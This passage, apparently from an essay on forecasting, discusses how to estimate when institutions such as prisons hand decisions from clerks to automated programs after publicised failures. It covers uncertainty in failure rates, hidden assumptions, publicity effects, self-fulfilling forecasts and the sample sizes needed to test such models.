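Visible failures are so rare that their rate is very uncertain. Two failures in four years are consistent, at 90% confidence, with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.6 a year. Across that range, with the other numbers unchanged, the five-year chance of a transfer runs from 25% to 63%. Reporting adds more uncertainty. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 self-driving incidents in almost eleven years of a public database, with an average delay of 170 days before a report. They concluded that statistical models were inadequate by themselves and that experts should use them to classify a risk in broad phases. A forecaster of AI authority could likewise give a range and explain which assumption affects it most.

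The four factors in *p* are matters of judgement. Raising each by 0.1 gives *p* = 0.19 and a five-year chance of 51%, while lowering each by 0.1 gives *p* = 0.04 and a chance of 30%. Forecasters may also forget to make the factors conditional. Because a finished product can encourage blame, readiness may be 0.55 instead of 0.4 given that people have blamed the clerk, which raises *p* from 0.096 to 0.13.

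The chain can also leave out routes to the same result. In England, the government justified its prison technology by blaming the system more than the clerks. Suppose people blame the system in the other 40% of failures that draw attention, and 10% of those failures lead to automation. That adds 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032 to *p*, a third of its original value. Failures can also delay automation during an inquiry, which the model doesn't include.

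A more difficult problem is that advocates influence which failures get attention and who gets blamed. A contractor can wait until its program is ready before telling journalists about a prison's mistakes, and a union can publicise every error the program makes. A researcher might find that machines often take over after publicised failures and conclude that the failures were responsible, when the contractor chose which failures to publicise. Inspectors' records of all mistaken releases, including those no newspaper covered, would help to separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the publicity.

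Publishing a forecast can also change the result. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry planned around. Publishing a 52% chance that prisons will adopt a blocking program might lead contractors to build one, or a union to organise against it. Forecasters can limit this problem by recording some forecasts privately with an independent body and publishing them after the deadline.

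Forecasts of transfers of authority are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI, because many organisations make such decisions and the results appear within a few years. A good test would compare the full model with a simpler one that uses only the background hazard. If the true five-year rate of transfer were 39%, researchers would need to follow about 50 independent organisations for an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 22%. Fifty prisons under one ministry would provide much less evidence, because the minister could decide for all of them at once.
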